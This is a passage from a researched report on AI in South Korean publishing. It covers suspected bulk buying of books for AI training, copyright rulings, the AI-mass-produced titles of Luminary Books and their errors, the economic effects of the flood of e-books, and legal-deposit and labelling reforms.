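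The bottom two rows are awkward for authors because, as long as other American courts follow Alsup, a company that wants a book can either pay $2,500 to its author and the same to the publisher, or buy a second-hand copy for a few dollars. The licence may offer cleaner files and less legal risk, but it has to compete with the price of a second-hand copy.

### Bulk buying in Korea

In mid-August 2026, an Arizona book distributor emailed Seoul Book Repository, a shop that had stopped selling used books two years earlier, and asked to buy used Korean books by the pallet or container. A container holds 50,000 to 80,000 books, according to The Korea Daily's *Mysterious Bulk Purchases in Korea Spark AI Training Fears* (2026). The distributor's staff flew to Korea and met with Yes24, a large bookseller, but then broke off contact.

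The company said that American demand for Korean books was growing, but the list of books it wanted doesn't fit that explanation very well. It sought single copies of as many different titles as possible, accepted damaged covers, and refused comics and children's books, which a shop serving Korean families would surely stock. The list suits someone training a model, since a second copy of the same book adds almost nothing to the training data. It might also suit a research library, though a library would have little reason to conceal its identity by using a distributor.

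The case that drew most attention came in October, when Kyobo Book Centre, Korea's largest bookstore operator, rejected a foreign company's order for 100,000 books, one copy of each title, regardless of subject. Kyobo said the company was buying for another party, which it would describe only as a data company (Song, 2026, *Kyobo rejects suspicious 100,000-book order amid AI copyright fears*). Lee (2026) reports in *Publishers seek safeguards over suspected AI book-buying spree* that ten overseas firms had approached Kyobo with much the same request since early in the year. Some denied that the books were for AI training.

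Nobody has publicly identified the final customers behind these requests, and neither Kyobo nor Yes24 made a sale. AI training is a reasonable but unconfirmed suspicion in both cases.

조 (2026), in *美 AI업체 한국어책 대량 구입 시도, 왜?*, reports that Woongjin Bookcen, a Korean book distributor, told the news agency Newsis it had signed a contract with Anthropic in 2024 and supplied books in 2025. Shipping records list four deliveries, totaling 3,113 boxes, to an American dealer that supplies Anthropic. Woongjin Bookcen said it had thought the contract was an ordinary export order and would now refuse any deal that might send books to an AI company. Anthropic was buying and scanning books for training in this period, so it almost certainly wanted these for the same purpose, although no public record shows which Korean titles it used.

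One estimate puts the Korean books that went abroad through such contracts at 166 tonnes, or about 410,000 copies.

The Arizona distributor preferred academic, business, science and history books to fiction. Microsoft's licence also covered nonfiction. If the distributor was buying for an AI company, that company probably wanted knowledge and everyday Korean more than a novelist's style.

Han Kang's *The Vegetarian* is among 21 books by 20 Korean authors that the Literature Translation Institute of Korea found on the Anthropic settlement's list. She is also one of the 30 authors whose works Chakrabarty and his colleagues used for fine-tuning. They trained on English translations, so the style their model learned from her work is partly her translator's.

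The publishers want to know who is buying, and they want to be paid. The Korean Publishers Association began surveying bookshops and distributors in October and plans to press the government for stronger copyright law. A separate group, the Korean Publishers Society, issued an appeal for fair compensation. More than 240 publishers and organisations signed it, along with 702 authors, translators and other individuals. Park Jung-in, a copyright specialist at Duksung Women's University, told Lee that rights holders can't easily use their rights because they can't find out what a company trained on. She wants a procedure that would let them check.

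Her proposal addresses the problem better than refusals by booksellers do, because Kyobo can stop an order for 100,000 books but can't do much about a hundred customers who each order a thousand.

### A Korean ruling and a plan for licences

Korean courts have already heard a case about books used as language data, and it involved the same distributor. The National Institute of Korean Language, a public body, paid Woongjin 3.06 billion won to collect written Korean for a corpus, a large body of text used to study language and, increasingly, to train AI. Woongjin Bookcen supplied material from an e-book business it had acquired. Publishers complained that the project had used about 16,000 e-books without permission, and 78 rights holders sued.

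They won at first instance and again on appeal, as Bizhankook's *National Institute of Korean Language 'Corpus' Project Copyright Lawsuit* reports. The appeal court held that a right to sell an e-book does not include a right to copy and process it as data. It rejected fair use because Woongjin was working for profit, even though the corpus served the public. It also noted that a market for licensing such material already exists. Woongjin has said it will not appeal further.

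The money was tiny. For each book the court took 70% of the e-book's list price, multiplied it by five copies, and then by the claimant's share of the rights:

10,000 won × 0.7 × 5 = 35,000 won

That is about $24 for the sole owner of a 10,000-won e-book. All 78 claimants together received about 3.44 million won, or roughly $30 each. Woongjin's contract had required it to spend at least 80% of its fee on clearing rights. Divided evenly among 16,000 e-books, that minimum would have been about 153,000 won per book, more than four times the damages in the example. Woongjin later agreed to pay publishers additional fees under a separate settlement, but a company considering only the court's formula would conclude that losing the lawsuit is cheaper than getting permission first.

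In November 2026 the Korean Publishers Association signed an agreement with AIWORKS, a company that tests AI systems, to supply publishers' books as training data with the owners' consent. According to KORIT's *韓国の図書大量海外流出に…出版文化協会、AIで「権利者保護」に着手* (2026), the association will negotiate with publishers and deal with customers, while AIWORKS will clean, structure and check the text. The licensing system is still a plan. No publisher has sold anything through it yet, and finding customers is one of the two sides' tasks.

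### Whether books can replace editors

Training on books is much cheaper than paying writers for edits. The Salesforce edits cost about $4,200, and the automatic editor that used some of them still didn't edit as well as the writers. Fine-tuning cost $81, plus the price of a set of e-books, and produced excerpts that trained writers preferred to their colleagues' work.

But it took 30 models to imitate 30 authors. Grok has to answer everyone, and a novelist's style would not suit a question about a tax form. xAI could fine-tune one model on many authors at once, but nobody has shown that it would keep what was good about each of them. Much of the writing xAI wanted also isn't published in books. Successful grant applications are mostly private, and novels don't contain chatbot replies to people who miss their cats.

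A book also contains no information about a particular model's mistakes. Engineers can get around this without an editor by building preference pairs that match an author's scene from a novel with the model's attempt at the same scene. But the two texts differ in almost every word, so a reward model could do well on such pairs just by recognising AI prose. The Salesforce edits were mostly small, so they show much more precisely what was wrong.

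An editor can also correct whatever new habits the next version of Grok picks up, which a novel from 2015 can't.

A company would probably do best to use both, first training the model on books to improve its prose and then hiring editors to correct the remaining faults. The editors would have less to correct, but the work would be harder because most of the clichés would be gone and what remained would be errors of judgment.

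An AI company that buys a novel also gets the work of the novel's editor. KORIT's report lists editing and proofreading among the reasons published text is valuable as data. None of the payments described here, from the HarperCollins licence to the Anthropic settlement, sets aside a share for editors.

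## Luminary Books and its 9,000 titles in a year

Luminary Books, a Seoul publisher founded by engineers in 2022, released about 9,000 titles in 2025. Critics say people did very little of the work. The company openly uses AI to write and produce its books, which cover subjects including economics, the humanities, fashion and food. By early 2026 it had become the best-known example of "click publishing", a Korean nickname (ttalkkak, the sound of a mouse click) for mass-producing books with AI and little human work.

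### Fourteen minutes a book

Nine thousand titles a year is about 25 a day, weekends included. One person working full time would have had 14 minutes for each, and a staff of ten about two hours and twenty minutes. Luminary's staff numbers are not public. King of Computer Media's *South Korea's One-Person Publisher Uses AI to Release 9,000 Books Yearly* (2026), from a Taiwanese technology site, calls Luminary a one-person publisher but gives no evidence.

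Dawn reports that a Korea Herald reporter made a 50-page children's book with ChatGPT in about an hour, using a handful of prompts. At that speed, four or five people could make 9,000 books in a year. Editing takes longer. The writers in the Salesforce experiment needed about three hours to edit 5,000 words. If a typical Luminary title had 20,000 words, which is a guess, editing the year's output at that pace would have kept about 50 people busy full time and cost some $3.5 million.

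Luminary says that it edits and reviews its books, but the only available account of that statement is secondhand and leaves unclear whether people do this work. In the Korean version of a bilingual blog post, *생성형 AI 확산에 따른 전자책 출간 증가와 그에 따른 AI 출판물 납본*, bangjuda (2026) writes that Luminary uses AI to publish books that have been through editing and review, which could mean that people check what the AI has written. According to the English version, Luminary uses AI to do the editing and proofreading. Luminary is not known to have explained which models it uses, who chooses the subjects, or how long anyone spends on a book.

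The books don't name their writers either. King of Computer Media gives the usual credit as "Luminary Books Educational Publishing Editorial Team". Readers can't check whether the author of a book on economics has studied economics, and no individual's reputation suffers if the book is wrong. xAI, by contrast, would only consider writers whose publications it could look up.

Luminary accounts for a small part of the growth in Korean publishing. The National Library of Korea issued 419,534 ISBNs in 2025, 13.5% more than in 2024. Annual growth had averaged about 2% over the previous five years. Assuming one ISBN per title, Luminary's share of the 2025 total was about 2%. Even if it had published nothing in 2024, more than four fifths of the increase came from elsewhere. The Korea Times found other small, unknown publishers releasing more than 100 books in a single month.

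The Korea Times also connects the flood of titles to a rise in the number of one-person publishing houses, from 5,580 in 2019 to 6,800 in 2023. AI can't explain much of that rise, since ChatGPT came out only in November 2022.

### The report of 17,000 titles

Bizhankook's *Over 150 'Click-and-Publish' AI Mass-Produced Books Registered in Public Libraries*, another Korean report, says that an unnamed "Publisher A" issued 17,000 e-books in 2025, most of them made with generative AI and all credited to an "Editorial Department". The article is undated but probably appeared in the first half of 2026, since it covers the whole of 2025 and the site's numbering suggests that it came before a story from the middle of 2026.

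Publisher A may be Luminary. Both firms credit their books to a nameless editorial group, and it would be odd if a publisher nearly twice as prolific as Luminary had not received similar attention. Double counting could explain the different totals, because each format of a book normally needs its own ISBN, and 9,000 titles in two formats would need 18,000. But that is a guess. The two bylines differ, though this could be because the English text of the article is a machine translation, and Bizhankook gives no other clue to Publisher A's identity. If they are two companies, together they issued about 26,000 titles, or 71 a day, which would be about 6% of the year's ISBNs.

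### Who published which mistakes

The table separates errors by publisher because people discussing click publishing often combine errors from several companies. It uses Bizhankook's letters for the publishers that Bizhankook did not name.

| Publisher | Book | Reported fault |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher A | A book on local food | Mixes two levels of formality |
| Publisher B | Most of its titles | Warns that links supplied by ChatGPT may be wrong |
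| Publisher C | A self-help book | Chapters of repetitive sentences |
| Publisher D | A guide to pairing food with drinks | Credits a French beer, 1664 Blanc, to the Korean brewer HiteJinro |
| Not named | An AI translation of Homer's *Odyssey* | Contains the internet slang *alppano*, roughly "not my business" |
| Luminary | 395 e-books | Too short, repetitive, or compiled from public material, according to the National Library |

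The food book switches between levels of formality, a fault that is more obvious in Korean than it sounds in English. Korean verb endings show how formal the writer is being, and a book normally keeps to one style. Switching is a bit like a cookbook alternating between "Add the onions" and "We kindly ask you to add the onions".

An editor who read the text once would have caught that mistake and the slang in Homer. The error about the beer would have been harder to catch, because the sentence may have read well and only someone who knew or checked the facts would have noticed. Bizhankook also objects that the same guide calls tteok-bokki "spicy rice cakes", but that is roughly what the dish is, so part of the complaint may have been lost in translation.

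Publisher B took its name from OpenAI and once released 100 books in a day. Publisher C uses a single pen name for self-help, song lyrics and stock-market guides. Publisher D used to publish study guides and computing books, so the problem isn't confined to companies set up to mass-produce text.

None of the errors in the table is known to come from a Luminary book, unless Publisher A is Luminary. King of Computer Media attributes unnatural phrasing and irrelevant illustrations to Luminary's titles, but its article closely follows The Korea Times, which describes those faults in AI books generally. The best evidence against Luminary is the National Library's opinion of the 395 e-books. These make up about 4% of a year's output, were all submitted between July and September 2025, and nobody knows whether they were typical.

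Human publishers also make mistakes, and no one appears to have compared error rates in AI books and ordinary ones on the same subjects. Journalists and readers went looking for the faults described above, so these examples show that some publishers skipped basic checks, but not how often they did.

Buyers did not reliably catch the problems. Bizhankook found at least 150 mass-produced AI titles in Korean public libraries, most of them acquired at readers' request. One library bought Publisher C's self-help book this way, although it repeated lines such as "I am a warrior full of pride!" The staff had no rule that allowed them to refuse it. Six libraries chose a plant book from Publisher B themselves in 2023. An official at one of them said that the library looks for recent books on the subjects it needs and can't investigate how they were written. At another, one or two librarians have to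 screen tens of thousands of books a year. When a publisher leaves out the editor, librarians may have to do part of the checking, or it may not be done at all.

### Luminary's defence

Luminary replied to its critics that AI is an established tool for improving productivity and quality in many industries, including publishing. It said many authors already use AI, and that a number of bestsellers from established publishers appear to contain largely AI-generated text. It did not name any of these books in the statement that The Korea Times quotes.

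The claim about authors is probably right. Nearly half of authors use AI to help with their work, according to survey evidence mentioned in *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary of American research from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation. The Week's *When bots write books* cites an NBER study that found AI-generated text in about half of the books published in 2025 and sold on Amazon, up from 23% in 2023.

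The claim about established publishers has some support too. The Week reports that Hachette cancelled the American release of *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard, because it suspected that AI had written much of it. Readers of the British edition had noticed that "sharp" or "sharply" appeared 159 times in 247 pages. Ballard says she didn't use AI, but an acquaintance who edited the book did. A Macmillan imprint had agreed to pay more than $2 million for a first novel by Jerry Falade, but the deal collapsed after his agents raised concerns about AI. Falade says he used it only for research. Fourteen publishers had bid for the American rights, so if AI wrote the novel, its writing impressed many professional editors.

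These cases make it plausible that AI text has reached bestseller lists unnoticed. But they don't help Luminary much, because its critics object to the number of books as well as the use of AI. Snowfox Publishing also encourages its editors to use AI, but to support their work rather than replace it. A publisher can use the same software as Luminary and still spend weeks on a manuscript.

Luminary could make a stronger case about access. AI makes it affordable to publish a short guide for only thirty readers, which no ordinary publisher would commission. Others in Korean publishing have made a related argument. According to Dawn, homemakers and high-school students have published books with the help of AI, and Seo Jin, who runs Snowfox, says that submissions have risen sharply, which helps small publishers that used to struggle to find enough good material. But a student using a chatbot is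 still an author who cares about one book. And a guide for thirty readers is only useful if it is accurate, which is doubtful if nobody who knows the subject has read it.

Korean libraries pay publishers for one copy of each new book they accept under the legal deposit system. People online accused Luminary of living off these payments, but the evidence supports its denial. Luminary said it had never received any, and the National Library confirmed this, bangjuda reports. All of its roughly 395 applications had failed. King of Computer Media's article nevertheless included a claim that Luminary had received over a million dollars in subsidies. That figure is almost certainly wrong, and is several times what the National Library paid all publishers for e-books in 2024. The applications don't prove that Luminary wanted the money, because the law requires publishers to deposit their books. Luminary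 threatened to take action against people who spread the accusation, and suggested that Korea might abolish the e-book deposit system.

It is unclear how Luminary earns its money. With costs this low, it wouldn't need a successful book. If each of 9,000 e-books sold a hypothetical five copies a year at a hypothetical price of 10,000 won, they would bring in 450 million won, or about $300,000, before the bookshops took their share. An ordinary publisher that sold five copies of a book would lose nearly everything it had spent on the author, the editor and the cover.

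### Labels, house rules and an unfinished code

Aladin, one of Korea's largest online booksellers, began asking publishers in 2025 to declare any use of AI, saying that readers want to know. It displays the answers on each book's page. An openly AI-based publisher like Luminary loses little from the label beyond some sales, while a publisher that wants to hide its methods can leave out the declaration. Readers also learn little from a label for "any use", since a carefully researched history with an AI-made cover could get the same one as an AI-written book that nobody has read. In September, an opinion piece on the Korean news site Newspim listed writing, translation, polishing, proofreading, cover design, illustration and audiobook production among the jobs AI now does in publishing.

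Communication Books, which publishes translated classics and nonfiction, went further and restricted its own authors' use of AI after readers asked whether AI had written its series of books about AI. Authors may not put AI-generated sentences directly into a manuscript, which the company treats as plagiarism. They are responsible for any errors AI introduces, can't credit it as a co-author, and must disclose in a preface or note that they used it as a support tool.

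These rules cover the right things, but the ban on AI sentences is hard to enforce. The Week describes an engineer whose science-fiction manuscript was rated as certainly AI-written by one detector, then as certainly human after he deleted a few sentences. Another detector rated the prose of Andrea Bartz, the thriller writer who sued Anthropic, as 82% AI-generated. Pangram claims to wrongly flag only one in 10,000 human texts. At that rate, if people had written every book that received a Korean ISBN in 2025, it would have wrongly flagged about 42 of them. Failing to detect AI text may be a more common error, since Pangram missed nearly all of the fine-tuned excerpts in the experiment with fifty authors' styles.

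Contracts may have more effect than labels. Choi Ah-young of Calm Down Library told The Korea Herald that some foreign publishers now forbid the use of AI for translation when they sell rights to Korea. A Korean publisher that breaks such a clause risks losing the book and its relationship with the foreign publisher. Choi also described a group chat of about 2,000 publishers in which editors regularly share cases of manuscripts written largely by AI. The chat offers some informal protection, but not against a company that produces its own manuscripts.

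Kyobo Book Centre tried to use its power as a retailer to limit AI-generated books. On 20 May 2026 it told publishers that new terms for digital books, due to take effect on 22 June, would exclude AI-generated titles from its rental services for members and businesses. Bizhankook's *Kyobo Book Centre Scales Back Revised 'AI Book Prevention' Terms* reports that the terms did not define an AI-generated book, and that publishers pointed out that an e-book might have an AI-made table of contents or have been copy-edited with AI. Kyobo had also added changes unrelated to AI. The Korean Publishers Society's legal review objected to about eight clauses, six of them on matters such as compensation for leaked files and Kyobo's right to stop selling a book.

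The two main publishers' organisations protested on 10 June, and Kyobo suspended the terms. After a meeting on 25 June, an official of the Korean Publishers Association said that the two sides had agreed to work on labels for AI-made books. The dispute reflected bargaining between publishers and a powerful retailer more than any wish to protect AI books, since the publishers supported the original aim. But the suspension left Kyobo's rental services without the planned restriction. Such services can suit mass-produced books well because subscribers may open a title they would never have bought.

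The Korean Publishers Association, which has more than 4,100 member publishers, has discussed an ethics code for AI. In February 2026 its executive director, Park Yong-soo, said the code was unfinished. A friend had recently sent him a photograph of an AI-made book with obvious typos, and he feared for readers' trust. But he said many publishers want to use AI to make their operations more productive, so it was hard to agree on a common position.

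The association is not known to have adopted the code by early December. Kim Tae-heon, who became its president in May, used his first press conference to discuss fair payment for books that AI systems read and a digital textbook platform with chatbots and automatic summaries, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *New Korean Publishers Association head discusses AI's impact*. In November the association agreed to work with Selectstar, which will prepare publishers' books for AI training and check the quality of the data, ZDNet Korea reported. The association also had a similar plan with AIWORKS. Publishers evidently find it easier to agree on payment from AI companies than on their own use of AI.

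In 2023, Amazon capped self-published submissions at three a day and required authors to disclose AI-generated content. That allows 1,095 submissions a year, so a company with Luminary's output would need nine accounts. The cap stops one person from uploading hundreds of books overnight, but it did not stop the total from growing.

### What a flood of books does to readers

In the research that NBER summarises, the economists Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel measured that growth and its effects on readers. They sampled more than 333,000 e-books at random to represent the roughly 10 million that appeared on Amazon between 2020 and 2025. They also collected every book in eight subcategories from 2008 to 2025, another 479,000 titles.

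About 100,000 new e-books came out each month between 2020 and 2022, rising to over 300,000 a month by late 2025. Travel and sports were among the categories that grew more than fivefold.

Reimers and Waldfogel measured a book's quality by how many ratings it had received from readers. They checked this measure against estimated sales and adjusted it for age, since a book from 2021 has had much longer to collect ratings than one from 2025. The number of ratings actually measures popularity, so a travel guide full of invented restaurants could still score well.

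Average quality fell, and it fell most in the categories that grew fastest. But readers don't choose books at random, so the average matters less to them than the number of good books available. Reimers and Waldfogel therefore also compared books at the same rank, such as the 200th-best book released in a category in a given month. An invented example shows why the two measures can move in opposite directions:

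| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New books in the category that month | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Good ones | 150 | 300 |
| Share that are good | 15% | 10% |
| The 200th-best book | Not good | Good |

The real data followed this pattern. Books ranked below the top 100 in their category and month were better than books at the same rank had been before, but the top 100 showed no statistically significant improvement. A reader who buys only the most popular new thrillers has therefore gained little or nothing, while someone who likes less popular books may have more good ones to choose from.

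Reimers and Waldfogel then estimated the change in consumer surplus, which is the difference between what readers would have been willing to pay for books and what they actually paid:

| Scenario | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| As many books as before, at the new lower quality | −13% |
| Actual growth, from 3.6 million books in 2020–22 to 6.7 million in 2023–25 | About +5% |
| Three times as many books as before | About +10% |

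On this estimate, the increase in new books made readers slightly better off, but that gain may not be due to companies like Luminary. Authors who first published after language models arrived produced a disproportionate share of the low-quality books. Those who were already writing before then published more than they used to, especially in 2025, and still accounted for much of the better work. A good part of the gain may have come from experienced authors who used AI to write faster, and readers might have had most of it without the mass-produced books.

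The growth closely matches the spread of ChatGPT, though timing alone can't show that AI caused all of it. The estimate also covers readers but not writers. The Week interviewed Jess Michaels, a romance novelist who has released 117 books since 1999, about as many as Luminary publishes in five days. While AI-assisted imitators have multiplied, her sales have dropped so far that she is thinking of giving up. If many authors like her stopped, readers would eventually lose some of the better books too.

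### Which findings fit Korea

The logic of the rank comparison should hold in any country, because a bad book that nobody buys does little direct harm to readers, and more attempts can produce more good books. The finding about new and established authors probably carries over too, because experience helps with choosing a subject and recognising a bad draft in Korean as much as in English. Luminary, founded the year ChatGPT came out, resembles the new authors.

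The gain for American readers would not be as large in Korea. American readers gained because releases nearly doubled between the two periods and some of the additional books were good. Korean ISBNs rose by 13.5% in 2025, so there were far fewer extra chances of a good book. The additional Korean books also came from a different mix of publishers. Experienced authors are an important source of the better new books on Amazon, while the Korean dispute is about companies that mass-produce reference and self-help books without naming an author.

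Ratings are also a poorer guide to the quality of such books. Romance readers know whether they enjoyed a novel, but people who buy an introduction to Egyptian mythology, a subject on which Luminary has published, usually know little about it and may give five stars to a book that confidently describes a god the Egyptians never worshipped.

The American estimate also leaves out the harms that Korean critics complain about most: demands on librarians' time, public money spent on books that the library later considers throwing away, and readers' loss of trust in books from unfamiliar publishers. Small, honest publishers would suffer most from that loss of trust because they have no famous name to reassure buyers.

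Aladin's labels could make a Korean study possible. A researcher could track the ratings and sales of books with and without a declaration of AI use, and have specialists check a random sample for errors. Publishers who failed to declare AI use would make the comparison less accurate, but it would still be better evidence than photographs of bad pages.

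## How Korean libraries and lawmakers responded

Anyone who publishes a book in South Korea must give copies to the state, which pays for one of them. This system, called legal deposit, dates from 1965, according to Lee's *Hakjisa, Harrison & Company, and Others Recognized for Depositing Publications*. It exists to keep a permanent record of what the country publishes. It became central to the argument about click publishing because it appeared to offer money for every title, however little work had gone into it.

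### How legal deposit works

Publishers deposit books under two laws, one for the National Library of Korea and one for the National Assembly Library, which serves parliament. Both laws provide for fair compensation to publishers, as 김 and 오 (2016) explain in *도서의 납본과 보상제도 개선방안에 대한 고찰*.

A publisher must submit a book within 30 days of publication, and must submit revised editions too. The National Library of Korea's *Legal Deposit* gives the usual number as two copies, or three from public bodies. The duty also covers e-books that have an ISBN. A publisher that doesn't comply may be fined up to 3 million won (about $2,000) and may have difficulty getting more ISBNs, bangjuda writes.

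Depositing an e-book takes little effort. The National Library of Korea's *전자책 납본 등록 안내*, an illustrated guide, shows the publisher logging in, picking the ISBN from a list, checking details such as the price, uploading a PDF or EPUB file, and choosing whether to claim payment. The system fills in the list price as the amount claimed. The rule for payment is:

payment = price × number of copies that readers can use (one)

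A publisher therefore receives 10,000 won, or about $7, for submitting a 10,000-won e-book. Publishers of printed books submit two copies and are paid for one.

*온라인 자료 납본․수집 지침* (2022), the National Library of Korea's guidelines for collecting online material, gives the library some protection against inflated claims. The library can refuse to pay more for an e-book than for the same book in print. If a publisher issues one book as both a PDF and an EPUB, with two ISBNs, the library takes both files but pays only for the EPUB. For unusually expensive items, it can ask for contracts, production costs or proof of sales. One accepted proof is at least 20 sales through three bookshops or distributors within a year of publication, not counting repeat purchases from the same account.

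### Why cheap books strain the system

The payment hardly matters to an ordinary publisher. If a book costs 10 million won to write, edit and design, 10,000 won covers a thousandth of that, and nobody would publish the book for the payment. But if software produces the book for almost nothing, most of the 10,000 won is profit. The library pays the same amount whether an editor spent a month on the text or nobody read it.

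Checking Luminary's 9,000 titles from one year, at ten minutes each, would take a librarian 1,500 hours, which is most of a working year. The library must also permanently keep whatever it accepts.

The National Library began accepting e-book deposits in 2016 and paid out 12.1 million won in the first five months, The Korea Times reports. In 2024 it paid 262.7 million won, about nine times as much per month. Some of that growth may be because the scheme was new in 2016. Without the totals for the years in between, nobody can tell how much came from AI books.

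There are no known comparable totals for printed books or for the National Assembly Library, which also pays for deposits, so the full cost of the system exceeds the e-book figures by an unknown amount.

### The million-dollar claim

The claim that Luminary took more than a million dollars fails on simple arithmetic. Luminary's average list price is unknown, so the table assumes 10,000 won a title:

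| | Won | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| The 395 e-books Luminary submitted, had the library paid | 3.95 million | 2,700 |
| All 9,000 of Luminary's titles from 2025, had the library paid | 90 million | 62,000 |
| What the library paid all publishers for e-books in 2024 | 262.7 million | 180,000 |
| The sum in the claim | 1.46 billion | 1,000,000 |

Luminary would have needed an average price of about 162,000 won ($111) to collect a million dollars on 9,000 titles. Even if the National Assembly Library had also paid the same price, that price would have had to be about 81,000 won. A publisher charging that much for short e-books would probably have had to show proof of sales.

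The mistake may have come from mixing up currencies. The article in King of Computer Media, a Taiwanese site, converts the library's 2024 payments into 5.63 million Taiwan dollars. A million Taiwan dollars is about 47 million won, or $32,000, which is a believable sum for a publisher of this size. That amount would still be wrong if Luminary and the library are right that Luminary received nothing.

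The second row of the table shows why the library was worried anyway. Luminary alone could have raised the 2024 bill by a third, and other companies could easily have done the same.

### The refusal of 395 e-books

On 4 February 2026 the National Library announced that it had refused Luminary's e-books. Library Learning Space (2026), a news digest for librarians, reports that the library had never turned down AI publications before. The library had also begun research on how to improve the deposit system. It promised closer checks on publishers that register more ISBNs than average, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Deposit of Mass-Produced AI Books Curbed*.

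The library found the 395 e-books too short, repetitive or compiled from public material. These reasons apply whether or not a book was made with AI, and all three were already in the library's guidelines in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out. Under those guidelines, the library rejects e-books with fewer than 50 pages of text, books padded with repeated passages, and collections of public material such as proverbs, laws and out-of-copyright literature.

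The library could already refuse the crudest AI books before then, so Library Learning Space is too broad in saying that it had to buy AI books at the regular price. A 60-page AI book without repetition or copied text was harder to refuse, even if it was full of mistakes, because factual errors were not a listed reason for refusal. The library could only have relied on a general exclusion for material without preservation value.

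That exclusion was legally weak because the library wrote the guidelines itself, while an act of parliament required it to take books and pay for them. A publisher could therefore argue that the library had no right to narrow that duty. Similar disputes had arisen before. In 2016, 김 and 오, who worked at the National Assembly Library, examined court cases about deposit, considered when a library may refuse a book, and called for clearer rules on compensation.

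Luminary applied to deposit only a small fraction of its titles. If it had fully obeyed the law, the library would have had more than 20 times as many applications to check. Luminary is not known to have paid a fine for the titles it left out, and other publishers that register many ISBNs also have poor deposit records.

### The 2026 amendment

The National Assembly amended the Library Act on 7 May 2026. The Asia Business Daily reports that the director of the National Library may now refuse material with low preservation value or change the number of copies a publisher must submit. The Library Materials Review Committee must consider the matter first. That committee already existed, and its jobs included settling payments for expensive items.

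The amendment had support from both main parties. Lee Hak-young and Lim Oh-kyeong of the Democratic Party and Cho Eun-hee of the People Power Party had each proposed a bill, and the chair of the Assembly's culture committee combined them. Cho argued that deposit exists to preserve knowledge and that publishers should not use it as a loophole to collect money.

Library Learning Space describes the new power as one to decline AI-generated publications. The Asia Business Daily describes a wider power, under which the library can judge any material by its preservation value. The library could then refuse a worthless book written by a person and accept a good one generated by AI. This seems right, since a reader in fifty years will care more about whether a book is accurate or interesting than about how long it took to write.

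But low-quality books can still be worth preserving. A historian studying how AI changed Korean publishing will need some of them, and if the library refuses them all, they may disappear when the company closes. The library already keeps plenty of low-quality text, since its guidelines provide for an annual copy of Korean websites in general, not just the good ones. It could also keep a sample of mass-produced books if the law let it do so without paying for them.

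The amendment also allows the state to reclaim payments that a publisher obtained improperly, presumably including those based on an invented price or faked sales. It is less clear that the state could reclaim money from a company that openly used AI, met the old requirements and received the normal payment.

The revised Library Act took effect on 3 December 2026, according to 김 (2026), in *UCI 웹툰·웹소설, 12월부터 국립중앙도서관에 의무 납본*, and The Asia Business Daily's *Webtoons and Web Novels to Be Preserved by the State*. Both articles cover new rules for online serials, and neither mentions the clauses on refusal and repayment. Those clauses probably took effect on the same day, but this is an inference. In May the criteria and method of review still had to be worked out, and no implementing rules or decisions under the clauses are known so far. If the clauses did take effect on 3 December, the library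 has had only two days to use them.

The same revision now also requires publishers to deposit webtoons (online comics) and web novels that carry a UCI, an identification code for digital content. 김 reports that by the end of May the library had issued 887,522 codes for 5,355 webtoons and 14,248 web novels. That is an average of about 45 codes per work, so most codes presumably belong to single episodes. In June the library had not yet decided how to pay for the deposits. If it paid 100 won per code, the works coded by the end of May would cost about 89 million won, a third of its 2024 bill for e-books.

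A company that wanted to profit from deposit would prefer serials to short e-books, because a language model can extend a serial indefinitely. The payment rule for web novels may therefore matter more than the power to refuse books.

### AI books in public libraries

The power to refuse deposits does not help local public libraries, which buy their own books. Bizhankook found at least 150 mass-produced AI titles by searching Chaekbada, a service that supports public libraries. Some came from self-publishing services such as Bookk and Kyobo's Purple, where AI books are hard to count, so the true number is probably higher.

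Most of these books entered libraries through readers' requests, which libraries accept unless an exclusion applies. The exclusions include sexually suggestive content, high prices, and requests made for commercial or political purposes, but not the use of AI. A district library in Seoul bought one of Publisher A's e-books for all its branches because a resident had requested it and a bookshop's e-book service stocked it.

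The person in charge of buying there said that refusing a book for a reason outside the list could bring complaints of censorship. That fear is reasonable, because a librarian who turns down a badly written book on politics cannot easily prove that the writing was the reason, and the reader who asked for it may well suspect it was the politics. A written rule protects both of them, as long as it concerns how the publisher made the book and not the opinions in it. For example, a library could decline reference books in which no named person takes responsibility for the facts.

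AI books can also get into libraries through routine buying. Librarians usually choose from bestseller lists, new releases and bookshops' recommendations, and often see only a title and a short introduction, which a chatbot can easily make plausible. One library in Seoul was considering putting AI books it had already bought into storage or throwing them away.

The sums are small so far. If each of the 150 titles cost 10,000 won, one copy of each would total 1.5 million won, or about $1,000. Even several copies of each would hardly affect library budgets nationwide. The larger concerns are staff time and the risk that someone trusts an inaccurate book because a library stocked it.

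Kim Jong-sung, a professor of library science at Keimyung University, told Bizhankook that overworked librarians increasingly rely on outside bookshops. He wants libraries to expand their guidelines on what to buy and to choose more of their books themselves. Expanding the guidelines would cost little, but libraries would need more librarians to do more of the selection.

### Why AI labels may not reach books

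A label would let librarians and readers decide for themselves. Korea's AI Basic Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires businesses that offer generative AI to tell users in advance that they use it and to label its output as AI-generated.

Books may fall outside this rule because it applies to companies that supply AI, and a publisher that writes a book with a chatbot and sells it is a customer of such a company. Luminary probably doesn't have to label books that it generates itself and sells as files, though it probably would if it ran a website where readers generated their own.

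Lawmakers have since proposed many changes to the Act, but none that would clearly close this gap. In *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, 안 (2026) counts nine bills between 22 June and 3 August. One, from Kim Woo-young and 16 colleagues, would remove the labelling duty where AI only helps with simple editing, such as generating a background or correcting colours. Another, from Ahn Cheol-soo, would require AI developers to add machine-readable marks, and services that use their models to add visible ones. A machine-readable mark is not much use to a book buyer, and a publisher may lose it by copying the text into a new file.

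In September 조 argued on the news site Newspim for putting the rule in the Publishing Industry Promotion Act instead. That law already requires publishers to enter an e-book's price in its bibliographic record and shops to display the price on the sales page. It could require the same for a declaration of AI use. Every shop would then have to do what Aladin now does by choice, and a librarian could check the declaration before buying.

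The proposal also fits the government's general approach. 조 reports in the newspaper Seoul Shinmun that the government decided in November to rely on the AI Basic Act and existing laws where possible, and to write separate laws only for gaps such as defence. No such amendment to the publishing law is known to have passed.

### Whether a rule can measure human work

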